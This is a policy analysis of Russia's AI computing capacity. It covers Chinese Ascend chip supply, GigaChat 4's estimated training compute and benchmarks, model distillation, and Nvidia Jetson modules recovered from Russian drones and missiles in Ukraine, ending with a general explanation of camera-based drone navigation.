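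Prices have risen too. In March, Reuters' sources expected the 950PR to cost about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) and a version with HBM about 70,000. By September the indicated price of the 950DT, which has HBM, was above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The March and September prices may be for different packages, since the later one is for a card with other components on it. Even so, a company with chips to spare would be unlikely to raise its prices this fast. Huawei conceded at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

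Chinese internet companies want more chips than Huawei can make. ByteDance alone has committed $5.6 billion to the 950PR. At Reuters' March price, that would buy:

**$5.6 billion ÷ $6,900 ≈ 812,000 chips**

This is more than the target for the year. The Information reported that the price had risen by 20% before mass production started. At the higher price, ByteDance's money would still buy about 676,000. The order may include servers or run beyond 2026, so it might not use up the entire supply, but Alibaba and Tencent have also placed large orders.

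### Sberbank's request

On 20 May 2026, during Vladimir Putin's visit to Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. He did not say which ones (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*). The Ascend 950 family is the most likely because its chips are the most advanced that China makes. The same day, Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration calling for closer cooperation on AI.

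Production takes eight months, so a wafer that SMIC started on the day of the interview would yield finished processors in January 2027. To supply Sberbank sooner, Huawei would have had to divert chips from customers who had ordered earlier.

No sale had become public by early December. That is weak evidence that none took place, because Huawei would have good reasons to keep such a deal quiet. But Gref made the request on television, and he and the Kremlin would probably have liked to announce a success. Sberbank may have received a small batch for testing, or nothing at all. Russian businesses have meanwhile been turning to Chinese AI models (The Moscow Times, *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges*, 2026), but they can run those on hardware they already have.

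Sberbank could make do with far fewer chips than a frontier developer. Gref spoke of using Chinese chips for GigaChat, and the 950PR is built mainly for inference, especially the stage when a model reads the user's text before it begins to answer. A few thousand would be very useful for that. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output would be 15,000 Ascends, equivalent to about 8,800 H100s, which is almost exactly the size of the 2024 shipment from India. The Chinese shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt that Huawei will supply Russia with a frontier cluster, but it is much weaker evidence against a smaller cluster that would still be useful.

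### A cluster of 200,000 chips

Suppose Russia wanted to match Colossus 1 as it was in February 2025, with 200,000 H100s. If one Ascend did the work of one H100, the cluster would take this share of Huawei's 950PR target:

**200,000 ÷ 750,000 ≈ 27%**

The true share is much higher. The Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100, so Russia would need around 400,000 of them, or 53% of the target. That assumes equally good software. If the Ascends achieved only three-quarters of the share of peak speed that H100s do, Russia would need 533,000.

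| Goal and assumption | Ascend 950s needed | Share of the 750,000 target |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100s, one Ascend equal to one H100 | 200,000 | 27% |
| 200,000 H100s, one Ascend equal to half an H100 | 400,000 | 53% |
| The same, with three-quarters of the H100's efficiency | 533,000 | 71% |
| Colossus 2 in November 2026, one Ascend equal to half an H100 | 2,950,000 | 393% |

There is some basis for treating the two chips as equal. Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200 in inference, which seems to contradict Epoch AI. The difference comes mostly from number formats. The 950PR can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed to about that of an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode. Developers often run finished models at 4 bits, but they generally train with 8 or 16. The 950PR also reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second,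 less than half the H100's speed, which slows both training and the stage of inference in which a model writes its answer.

The 950DT would be a better training chip, with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. But Epoch AI expects only 320,000 in 2026, too few for the cluster even if Huawei sold every one to Russia. The older 910C can do more calculations per second than either. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A mixed cluster is possible in principle, but the slower chips would delay the faster ones unless engineers divided the work very carefully.

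Huawei's one real strength is connecting large numbers of chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips at full speed, while a rack of Nvidia's Blackwells links 72. A planned successor will link 8,192, although chips at opposite ends will share links that can become congested. A buyer with weak chips and plenty of electricity could make good use of such a system, but the buyer would still have to purchase all the chips and the optical connections between them.

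Money would be a smaller obstacle than supply, at least for the chips. At the March price, 400,000 Ascends would cost $2.8 billion. Russia's oil sales to China bring in that much in under a month if two million barrels a day sell at $60 each, and Russia can spend the proceeds in China. A whole data centre costs far more. Huawei's Horinger site, which has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and its computers draw 170 megawatts. At the same ratios, a site with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would cost about $16 billion and its computers would draw about 420 megawatts. Sberbank's 2024 profit was around $21 billion at early-2026 exchange rates, so the bank could not easily pay for such a site alone.

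The finished cluster would only match a machine that held the record almost two years ago. If it ran without breakdowns, it could do the computation of a current frontier training run in about five months.

### Would China sell?

Domestic demand is the best reason to expect China to refuse to supply Russia. Every Ascend chip sent to Russia is one that ByteDance or Alibaba cannot have, and the Chinese government wants these companies to compete with American ones. Fear of American sanctions is a second reason, though it matters less for Huawei than for SMIC and Huawei's memory suppliers and banks.

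Distrust also hinders the chip trade between China and Russia. In December 2022 the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that China had banned exports of its Loongson processors, which are designed for ordinary computers, to Russia and other countries because the Chinese military used them. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that an internal document from the FSB, Russia's security service, called Chinese intelligence "the enemy". Russian officials who think this way would hesitate to run a national AI model on Chinese hardware, though they may have no better option.

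Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* argues that American controls are creating conditions for a chip alliance between China and Russia. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, said he saw no way for Russia to expand its computing power affordably with Western products alone. He thought the Russian defence industry could still pay for Western chips in individual weapons, but civilian companies could not. There are signs of closer ties. Tramplin Electronics, a young Russian company, sells the Irtysh processor, which is based on a Loongson design, so the reported ban of 2022 evidently did not keep Loongson's designs out of Russia. Element has reportedly begun making chips in China for Chinese cars.

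These examples are good evidence of a growing trade in ordinary chips and chipmaking skills, but they provide little evidence about AI chips. Irtysh is a general-purpose processor, and car chips usually come from old production lines. Nvidia still had about 84% of unit sales in the Russian market for AI accelerators in 2025, according to the consultancy TAdviser. The most popular model was the RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card. The market was worth 62.7 billion roubles (roughly $830 million), about a seventh of ByteDance's commitment to a single Huawei chip. A seller with limited supply therefore has little commercial reason to put Russia first.

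American policy may only partly explain the trade. Sanctions clearly explain why Russia is looking for Chinese chips, but they are a weaker explanation of why China is making them. Mishel Kondi, another C4ADS analyst, points out that China announced its self-sufficiency programme, Made in China 2025, in 2015, years before the chip controls.

Consumer graphics cards could become a more important Chinese export than Ascend chips. Lisuan Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has begun shipping a gaming card for about $480 that performs roughly like Nvidia's RTX 3060, a mid-range model from 2021. The card is powerful enough to train image-recognition networks, and ByteDance is not competing to buy it. China could therefore help Russian military AI considerably without exporting any Ascend chips.

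### What would change the answer

A surplus of Chinese chips would remove the main obstacle. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. A cluster equal to 200,000 H100s would then use less than 2% of Huawei's annual output. But Chinese demand may well grow just as fast, and a cluster of that size would be far from the frontier by then. Huawei has said that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". Falling prices and large Ascend sales to buyers elsewhere in Asia or the Middle East would be early signs that China had chips to spare.

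China could also pass on old chips when it replaces them. Horinger runs on Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, which its owners will presumably retire eventually. If all of them went to Russia in working order, they could in theory complete a current frontier training run in about a year. For now, the shortage makes even old chips valuable in China, and Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Secondhand clusters would also need spare parts and software updates from Huawei, which China could cut off at any time.

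Renting out computing power seems the easiest way for China to help. No customs office would record a delivery, and the owner could cut off the customer when Chinese demand rose. The American rule on screening remote users of H200-class chips would not cover Ascend chips. A tenth of the Horinger site would give a Russian customer the equivalent of 8,100 H100s, nearly as much as the shipment from India. The customer would need more than three times the whole site's capacity to complete a frontier training run in 100 days.

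## What installed computers and released models show

On 26 November 2026 Sberbank released GigaChat 4, the largest Russian language model so far, and let anyone download it. A published model is good evidence of its maker's computing power, because its size and the amount of text it was trained on can be used to roughly estimate the computation. GigaChat 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 0.5% of a frontier training run. One or two thousand H100s could do that in a few months, and customs records suggest that Russia has imported several times as many.

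### Russia's AI computers

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian companies publicised their AI computers. By the end of 2021, Sberbank and the search company Yandex had put five machines on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

| Machine | Owner | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sberbank | 1,200 V100s | 76 |
| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | 792 A100s | 250 |
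| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100s | 502 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100s | 343 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100s | 346 |

The A100, the generation before the H100, has about 32% of the H100's 8-bit speed. The V100 is older and has no fast 8-bit mode, so the table uses its 16-bit speed. The five machines together come to about 1,500 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of Colossus 2's total.

Russia's national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin updated in February 2024, aims to raise the country's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop by 2030. (An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second.) The 2022 figure almost exactly matches the combined score of the seven Russian machines then on the TOP500, so the strategy probably counts 64-bit operations, as that ranking does. An H100 peaks at 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 15,000 of them would meet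 the 2030 target. Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of nearly 100 times that many H100s.

Universities have much less computing power. HSE University in Moscow reports that its cHARISMa supercomputer, which ranks tenth in Russia, reached 3.5 petaflops after an upgrade in December 2025. If that is also 64-bit arithmetic, about 50 H100s would match it. HSE expects a second machine, mainly for large language models, by the end of 2026. Its advertised speed of more than 360 petaflops is about a hundred times cHARISMa's, but it is for 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits the machine would probably run at half that speed, equivalent to 91 H100s, and would need more than two years to do the computation used to train GigaChat 4. Moscow State University launched a bigger machine, MSU-270, in 2023 and gave its speed as 400 petaflops for AI work. That equals about 200 H100s if the figure is for 8-bit numbers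 and 400 if it is for 16-bit ones.

The five company machines and the 8,888 H100s that may have arrived from India in 2024 add up to about 10,400 H100-equivalents. If every item in Yle's count of Nvidia goods were also an H100, the total would be 14,000, just under 1% of Colossus 2. These totals are rough because untraced imports would raise them and broken or resold chips would lower them.

Most Russian companies use far weaker hardware. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that the most common graphics processor among surveyed companies was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card from 2021 with 16 gigabytes of memory. Use of graphics processors in Russian clouds rose 507% in a year. But a survey of ordinary companies is weak evidence about the few that own large clusters.

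Buildings and electricity are a smaller problem than chips, at least for now. Russian data centres together had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid connections in April 2024, according to The Russia Program, less than three times what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. In November 2024 large banks including Sberbank complained that finding land for a 60-megawatt site in Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years. But one such site could power around 40,000 H100s, several times the documented total. A frontier cluster of 290,000 would need about seven such sites. The energy ministry has proposed a "take or pay" rule for data centres from 2027, *Vedomosti* reported in November 2026, which may make developers more careful about reserving power.

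### What it took to train GigaChat 4

GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for any one token, according to Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. In each specialised layer the model chooses eight of 256 "experts", or blocks of parameters, and adds one that it always uses. Sberbank aimed to train it on 20 trillion tokens, up from about 11 trillion before. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

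**6 × 41 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is a little less than Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1 and about 1% of the figure for Grok 4. It covers only the main training run, not the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

A thousand H100s running at 40% of their 8-bit peak would train GigaChat 4 in 72 days. A Russian team might well achieve a lower percentage. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which works out to about 17% of the 8-bit peak. At that rate, GigaChat 4 would take 4.2 million chip-hours, or nearly three months on 2,000 H100s.

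Sberbank almost certainly used chips it could not have legally bought from Nvidia. Its model card for the previous version, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, specifies training in "native FP8", an 8-bit format that the H100 introduced and the A100 lacks. None of the five pre-war machines could have done this in hardware. Christofari Neo would also have needed more than a year and a half to train GigaChat 4, even if it did nothing else. The newer chips may have been in Russia or in a rented data centre abroad, and nobody can tell which from the finished model.

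Before the release, experts told *Vedomosti* they estimated the development cost at 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $80 million). Renting enough H100s for the main training run at $2.50 an hour would cost only $4 million to $10 million. The rest presumably went on experiments, failed runs, data, staff and later training, and perhaps on a large premium for smuggled hardware.

### How good are the Russian models?

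Sberbank's scores for GigaChat 4 are high, but nobody outside the company helped produce them. Antipov notes that every comparison used the developers' own method and needs independent checking. The next table lists three of the scores beside earlier results that American developers reported for their own models.

| Test | GigaChat 4, November 2026 | DeepSeek 4.1 | Similar American scores |
|---|---|---|---|
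| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 80.9% | not given | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9%, November 2025 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 71.3% | 61.8% | Claude Opus 4.6, 65.4%, and GPT-5.3-Codex, 77.3%, February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 23.9% | 43.4% | Grok 4, 25.4%, July 2025 |

On these figures, GigaChat 4 is nine to 16 months behind the leading American models. The true lag could be longer, because developers learn to train for well-known tests, and the tests cover only part of what the newest models can do. GigaChat 4's weakest result is on academic knowledge, which is harder to improve with a few months of training on coding tasks.

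Small changes in how a company runs a test can affect scores more than the differences between models do. In its July model card, Sberbank reported that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.5% on Terminal-Bench. In November, when Sberbank compared it with GigaChat 4, it reported 64.7% and 30.3% for the older model. The card describes a version that answers without reasoning first, so the later scores may come from a separate reasoning version or from different agent software. Either would be legitimate, but a reader who compares a July score with a November one will badly misjudge the rate of progress.

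Sberbank also chose carefully which models to compare with its own. Its press release, published as ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), places GigaChat 4 in the leading group with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and the French company Mistral, but includes no American models. GigaChat 4 came first in Russian-language conversation, with 86 points against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. This is plausible because Sberbank has more reason than Alibaba to collect good Russian text.

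Yandex makes smaller models. In September 2026 it released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, according to Монахова in *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM*. Even if it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would have taken less than a tenth of the computation used to train GigaChat 4. Yandex reports that the model beats models from DeepSeek and Nvidia in programming and olympiad mathematics, but the publisher Open Systems describes it as an experiment for testing the design of a future reasoning model. Yandex also claims that a commercial model, Alice AI LLM Flash, gives better answers than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of business tasks (www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026)). GPT-5.4 mini was OpenAI's cheap model, so narrowly beating it is not evidence that Yandex has caught up with the frontier.

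### Earlier claims of parity

In November 2025, Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, called the new GigaChat Ultra Preview the equal of "ChatGPT 5.0" (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, 2025, *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*). Sberbank's own later figures do not support this. Its model card lists a score of 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, the preview's successor, while OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5. Unlike GigaChat 3.1, GPT-5 could reason at length before answering, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

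Vedyakhin was more candid about hardware, saying that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing power, mainly because of sanctions, and that the gap would probably grow. He estimated that the United States and China were six to nine months ahead, and said of the shortage, "What we can't achieve with sheer numbers, we achieve with skill". Andrey Sokolov, a senior director at HSE, has also admitted that the university's computing capacity is no longer sufficient. Both men want more investment in Russian computing, so they have some reason to stress the shortage, but the chip counts support their claims.

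Outsiders have sometimes been too pessimistic about Russian models. In June 2025, Clark (2025) concluded in *Import AI 417*, based on an early GigaChat paper, that Russia would not compete at the frontier and would struggle even among small open-weight models. The frontier prediction has held up well, but the one about small models looks doubtful because GigaChat 3.5 roughly matched DeepSeek V3.2, a model from late 2025, in Sberbank's tests about seven months later. If independent testers confirm the scores for GigaChat 4, Russia has at least one competitive open-weight model.

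Sanctions may not be the main reason Russia trails the leaders in AI. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and the concentration of political power, and calls GigaChat a niche product that mostly serves the Russian state sector. He cites Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder that now supplies AI computing power to Microsoft. Nebius shows that people from the Russian industry can build large clusters elsewhere. But a company in the Netherlands is outside both the sanctions and the Russian political system, so its success can't show which matters more.

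### Own weights or Chinese ones?

The Russia Program argued in 2026 that leading Russian companies build their AI on Chinese models. Its clearest example is T-Bank, whose T-Pro models start from Alibaba's Qwen. T-Bank says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program also wrote that some of the best-known models from Sberbank and Yandex are "reportedly" Chinese models with extra training, and that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch.

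That last claim is too strong, at least for Sberbank. The company says it has trained its flagship models from scratch since GigaChat 3, which Business Report covered in *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025). It has also published the base version of GigaChat 4 and intermediate results from its training. Outsiders can use these to check whether the model started out poor and improved gradually, as a model trained from scratch should, or was already good at the start. A company that had merely retrained DeepSeek's weights would run a considerable risk of being found out if it released this material.

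The evidence is mixed on whether Yandex trains its models from scratch. Yandex said in 2025 that it had started YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen's weights, and a tracking site's page, *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, describes the first Alice AI LLM as starting from open-source weights too. But Darth Sahara (2026), in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, reports that Yandex trained its 80-billion-parameter model of September 2026 without anyone else's weights.

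Russian companies have political reasons to stress their independence. Vedyakhin wants public services, health and education to use original Russian models, not "retrained foreign models". In July 2026 the Russian parliament passed a law that gives preference in state purchasing to "trusted" models, which federal agencies have checked for security (Gateway House's *The Kremlin*). Gateway House, an Indian think tank, considers the result a working sovereign AI ecosystem, from chips to applications. The word "sovereign" fits GigaChat's weights better than its hardware, since Sberbank suggests running GigaChat 4 on two servers with eight Nvidia H100s each.

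Sberbank also depends on Chinese research. GigaChat 4 handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method for reading only the most relevant parts of earlier text. GigaChat 3.5 combines other DeepSeek techniques with some of Sberbank's own. Using other developers' methods is normal in AI research and takes far less computing power than finding them independently.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

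A developer who fine-tunes a model starts from finished weights and continues training on a smaller set of examples. The model keeps most of what it learned, so the developer needs computation only for the extra tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. A Russian company that trained the 32-billion-parameter version on another 100 billion tokens of Russian text would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 1/180 of the original computation. Sixty-four H100s could finish that computation in nine days.

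Further training a foreign model can work better than training a new one from scratch with too few chips. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper on T-Bank's model, describes a gap in capability between early Russian-made models and foreign ones such as Qwen and Llama. T-Bank's first T-pro, a Qwen model trained further on Russian text, then became the best open Russian model on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark.

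Distillation transfers a model's ability through its answers instead of its weights. The developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, often with the reasoning, and trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek tested how much this helps by training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copy trained by large-scale trial and error on problems with checkable answers solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The copy trained on examples from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model solved 72.6%, and R1 itself solved 79.8%.

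The student model did well because it learned from R1, which someone else had already paid to train, but it still fell short of R1. A state that relies on this method must wait for a stronger model that is open enough to copy, so it will usually get the abilities that the leaders had some months earlier. Further training can make a student better than its teacher at a narrow task, which may be all that a ministry or an army wants, but surpassing the teacher at all tasks requires the computing power that the state was trying to save.

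Distillation may also have helped models that count as trained from scratch. Sberbank used about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which is text generated by a model, for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*. If a strong foreign model generated that text, GigaChat will have gained some of its ability, though the weights would still be Sberbank's own.

### Can better algorithms replace chips?

If methods improve quickly enough, a shortage of chips may matter much less than one would expect from chip counts alone. DeepSeek became the standard example in early 2025. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used more than ten times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better. DeepSeek put the cost of the V3 run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. After it released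 R1 in January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

Some people in the Russian industry hope to repeat this. Stanislav Yezhov of the software company Astra Group suggested that the work Russian developers do on algorithms to make up for limited computing power could become a competitive strength (bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025)).

GigaChat 4 provides surprisingly good support for this view. Sixteen months after Grok 4, it scored within two percentage points of that model on Humanity's Last Exam, with about a hundredth of the training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. That trend alone would have cut the compute needed to a quarter over 16 months. Several things could explain the much larger reduction. Grok 4 was inefficient by the standards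 of its time, and the estimate for GigaChat 4 leaves out its later training. Sberbank may also have gained from synthetic data, and questions from a well-known exam tend to leak into training text. Even so, a forecast based only on Russia's chip counts would have predicted a weaker model.

But the leaders use the same algorithms and have more chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them as easily as Sberbank did. Google reported 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a year before GigaChat 4 reached 23.9%. DeepSeek 4.1 scores almost 20 points higher than GigaChat 4 on the same test, although GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek's attention method. DeepSeek itself still treated chips as important, since it went back to Nvidia when Huawei's chips failed.

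The 2026 results therefore support both sides, on different questions. Better algorithms and copying let Russia reach a given level of ability about a year after the leaders, with a tiny fraction of their hardware, but have not let it overtake them. Epoch AI's trend implies that in about five years, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of Sberbank's largest, would be enough to train a model of late-2026 frontier quality. Copying could shorten the wait considerably, but the frontier would advance in the meantime.

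### Iranian and North Korean models

Iranian developers mostly adapt small foreign models. The University of Tehran's PersianMind started from Meta's Llama 2, and the Iranian company Part AI built its Dorna model on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Training a model of that size on another billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly a week on the four gaming cards used to train PersianMind. In March 2025 Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform, reportedly based on open-source software. None of these projects is evidence of a large training run in Iran.

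Hardware may again be only part of the reason. Kiselev writes that sanctions helped Iranian technology companies in the 2010s, until members of the elite seized the successful ones and many entrepreneurs gave up.

North Korea has no known language model that outsiders can download and test. State media apparently showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University using ChatGPT in early 2025, which suggests interest in such models but doesn't show whether North Korea can train one. Iran and North Korea can now both download GigaChat 4 under a licence that permits almost any use. The model needs sixteen H100s, more than either country is known to have, but a smaller version with 37 billion parameters runs on a single H100.

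### Secret military models

A published model shows only the minimum a state can do. Sberbank has good commercial reasons to release its best work, but an army or intelligence service has none, and Russia's military and intelligence services may have models that nobody outside has seen.

The hardware limits how good a secret model could be. The highest documented total is 14,000 H100-equivalents. If the armed forces took all of them, leaving none for Sberbank and Yandex, and ran them as a single cluster at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster large enough to do it in 100 days would be very hard to hide.

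Adapting an existing model in secret is far easier. A military laboratory could download GigaChat 4 or a Chinese model, train it further on intelligence reports or intercepted messages, and run it on two servers in an ordinary office building. This work would not show up in benchmarks, customs records or satellite photographs, and the resulting model could be useful to an army even if it were far behind the frontier.

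## What recovered weapons show about autonomous navigation

Most military AI is secret, but many weapons come down in Ukraine, where investigators take them apart and can sometimes read their software. They have found small Nvidia computers in at least eight types of Russian weapon. In the best-documented case, a drone with one of these computers probably chose its own target. Wrecks are much weaker evidence of how many such weapons Russia has or how well they work.

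### From wreck to database

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces diverted weapons, has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Its investigators photograph parts where they find them and enter the markings in a database. They then ask each part's manufacturer who bought it, and try to follow the part from buyer to buyer. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study written with CAR, reports that CAR had recorded well over 12,000 components since February 2022 and sent more than 1,500 trace requests.

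A part's markings don't always show who made it or where. Manufacturers have confirmed to CAR that some of the parts are counterfeit, and a brand's home country is often not where the chip was made. Samsung, for example, manufactures Nvidia's Jetson Orin processors. Investigators also see only some of the weapons that fall, and a weapon that works properly destroys much of its own electronics, so the wreckage probably over-represents weapons that failed.

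Production dates are stronger evidence of continued supply. CAR found a part made in January 2023 in an Iranian Shahed drone that came down in Ukraine that April, so parts were still reaching the drone's manufacturer a year into the war.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes its findings on a portal called War & Sanctions. DroneXL (2026) describes entries with 3D models, lists of foreign parts and links to the shell companies involved in buying them. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency has a separate database, to which it added parts from the Lancet attack drone in February 2024 (NACP, 2024).

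The American lawyer Jackson (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* that the War & Sanctions portal held 6,377 component records and 214 weapon entries by 13 November 2026. Nine of the component records, about 0.14%, list Nvidia as the manufacturer. This small share is not very surprising, because a weapon may need hundreds of transistors and voltage regulators but only one AI computer. The number of records also does not show how many weapons contain Nvidia parts, since one record could represent a single prototype or thousands of identical drones.

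The agency publishes these findings partly to win support for tougher sanctions, so it has a reason to draw attention to Western parts. Its identifications are still fairly good evidence, because outsiders can check photographs of labelled hardware.

### Nvidia computers in Russian weapons

The nine records cover seven weapons or weapon families. The *New York Times* added an eighth, the Molniya, in August 2026. Most of the parts are Nvidia Jetson edge modules.

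| Weapon | Nvidia part | Date of publication | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin in a Chinese Leetop A203 computer | 9 June 2025 | Navigation and target selection |
| Shahed-136 MS001 | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | 27 June 2025 | Target recognition |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 12 August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | 24 August 2026 | Navigation and target selection |
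| Lancet attack drone | Jetson-based module | In the database by November 2026 | Target tracking |
| Zala reconnaissance drones, Zala T-20, Klyn | Mostly Jetson parts | In the database by November 2026 | Not published |

The V2U is a small drone with a 1.2-metre wingspan that carries up to 3.5 kilograms for about an hour. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* notes that it has only one satellite-navigation module, consistent with a design that relies mainly on its camera. The drone also has a two-way mobile data link, so an operator could intervene where there is coverage.

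The Lancet depends more on its pilot. According to dev.ua's *GUR discovered 62 foreign components in the Lancet and Scalpel drones*, an operator still steers both the Lancet and the similar Scalpel drone in real time. Investigators have seen attempts to add autonomous guidance in the Lancet but not in the Scalpel. A Jetson in a Lancet is therefore weak evidence that the drone can find targets by itself.

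There is less published evidence on the S-71M, a new air-launched missile. Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, gives the marking on its Nvidia module as TE980M-A1. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) concludes only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026) goes further and describes a missile that can circle an area and choose its own target. Its designers may intend that, but the module could also just process video or guide the missile in its last few seconds.

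Such findings are sometimes misreported as they spread. OODA Loop reports that investigators found 35 components in the missile that should be under export control, but the Ukrainian agency had announced 35 new parts from several weapons, including a Geran-2 drone and a Kinzhal missile. OODA Loop also notes that Nvidia released the Orin NX 16GB a year after ending direct sales to Russia, so the missile's module cannot have come from old Russian stock.

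### Iranian designs and their Russian versions

Russia makes its own versions of Iran's Shahed-136 drone, called the Geran-2. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down one numbered MS001 in the Sumy region. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) identifies its computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a retail package Nvidia sells to students and hobbyists. A manufacturer in mass production would more likely buy bare modules in bulk, so the kit suggests a trial or a small series.

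UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed-136 with a camera* reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the module compares the camera's view with stored models to choose a target or correct the aim. The drone also carried a radio modem that could send video to an operator, so its Jetson may have helped a person aim, chosen targets alone, or done both at different times.

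It is also unclear who built MS001. UNN quotes the agency as saying that the fuselage and layout pointed to Iranian production. Litnarovych, citing an analysis from the same agency, writes in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* that the parts were probably Iranian and the final assembly Russian. A drone finished in Iran would show that Iran can obtain Jetsons and write software for them, but if it was finished in Russia, its AI might be entirely the work of Russian engineers.

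Of the 97 foreign components in Litnarovych's list, 65 came from American brands and eight from Chinese ones. Older Shaheds were just as dependent on imports. CAR identified the brands of more than 1,400 parts in 20 of these drones, and all but 15 of the parts came from outside Russia and Iran.

Russia now seems to be passing know-how back to Iran as well. In early 2026, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russia was supplying Iran with Russian-made Shaheds, according to the Atlantic Council's *From drones to rocket fuel, China and Russia are helping Iran*. If any of them carry a working Jetson, Iran could copy the software without training a model. No published teardown has shown this yet.

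North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with AI, but outsiders have had no wreck of one to examine. They have examined North Korean missiles, and CAR found more than 290 components, all foreign, in the remains of one that hit Kharkiv in January 2024.

### How a drone finds its way without satellites

A drone normally gets its position from satellites, and a pilot steers it by radio while watching its video. Jamming can cut off both signals, so designers have the drone navigate with its camera and an onboard computer instead.

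The computer can estimate movement from camera images of the ground, a method called visual odometry. It picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a roof, and finds them again in the next. It then uses the shift in those points, the drone's height and its motion sensors to work out how far the drone has flown and in which direction. This takes fairly simple arithmetic, repeated many times a second, and doesn't need a trained network. But small errors add up. If the estimate is off by 2% of the distance flown, the drone will be 800 metres from where it should be after 40 kilometres.

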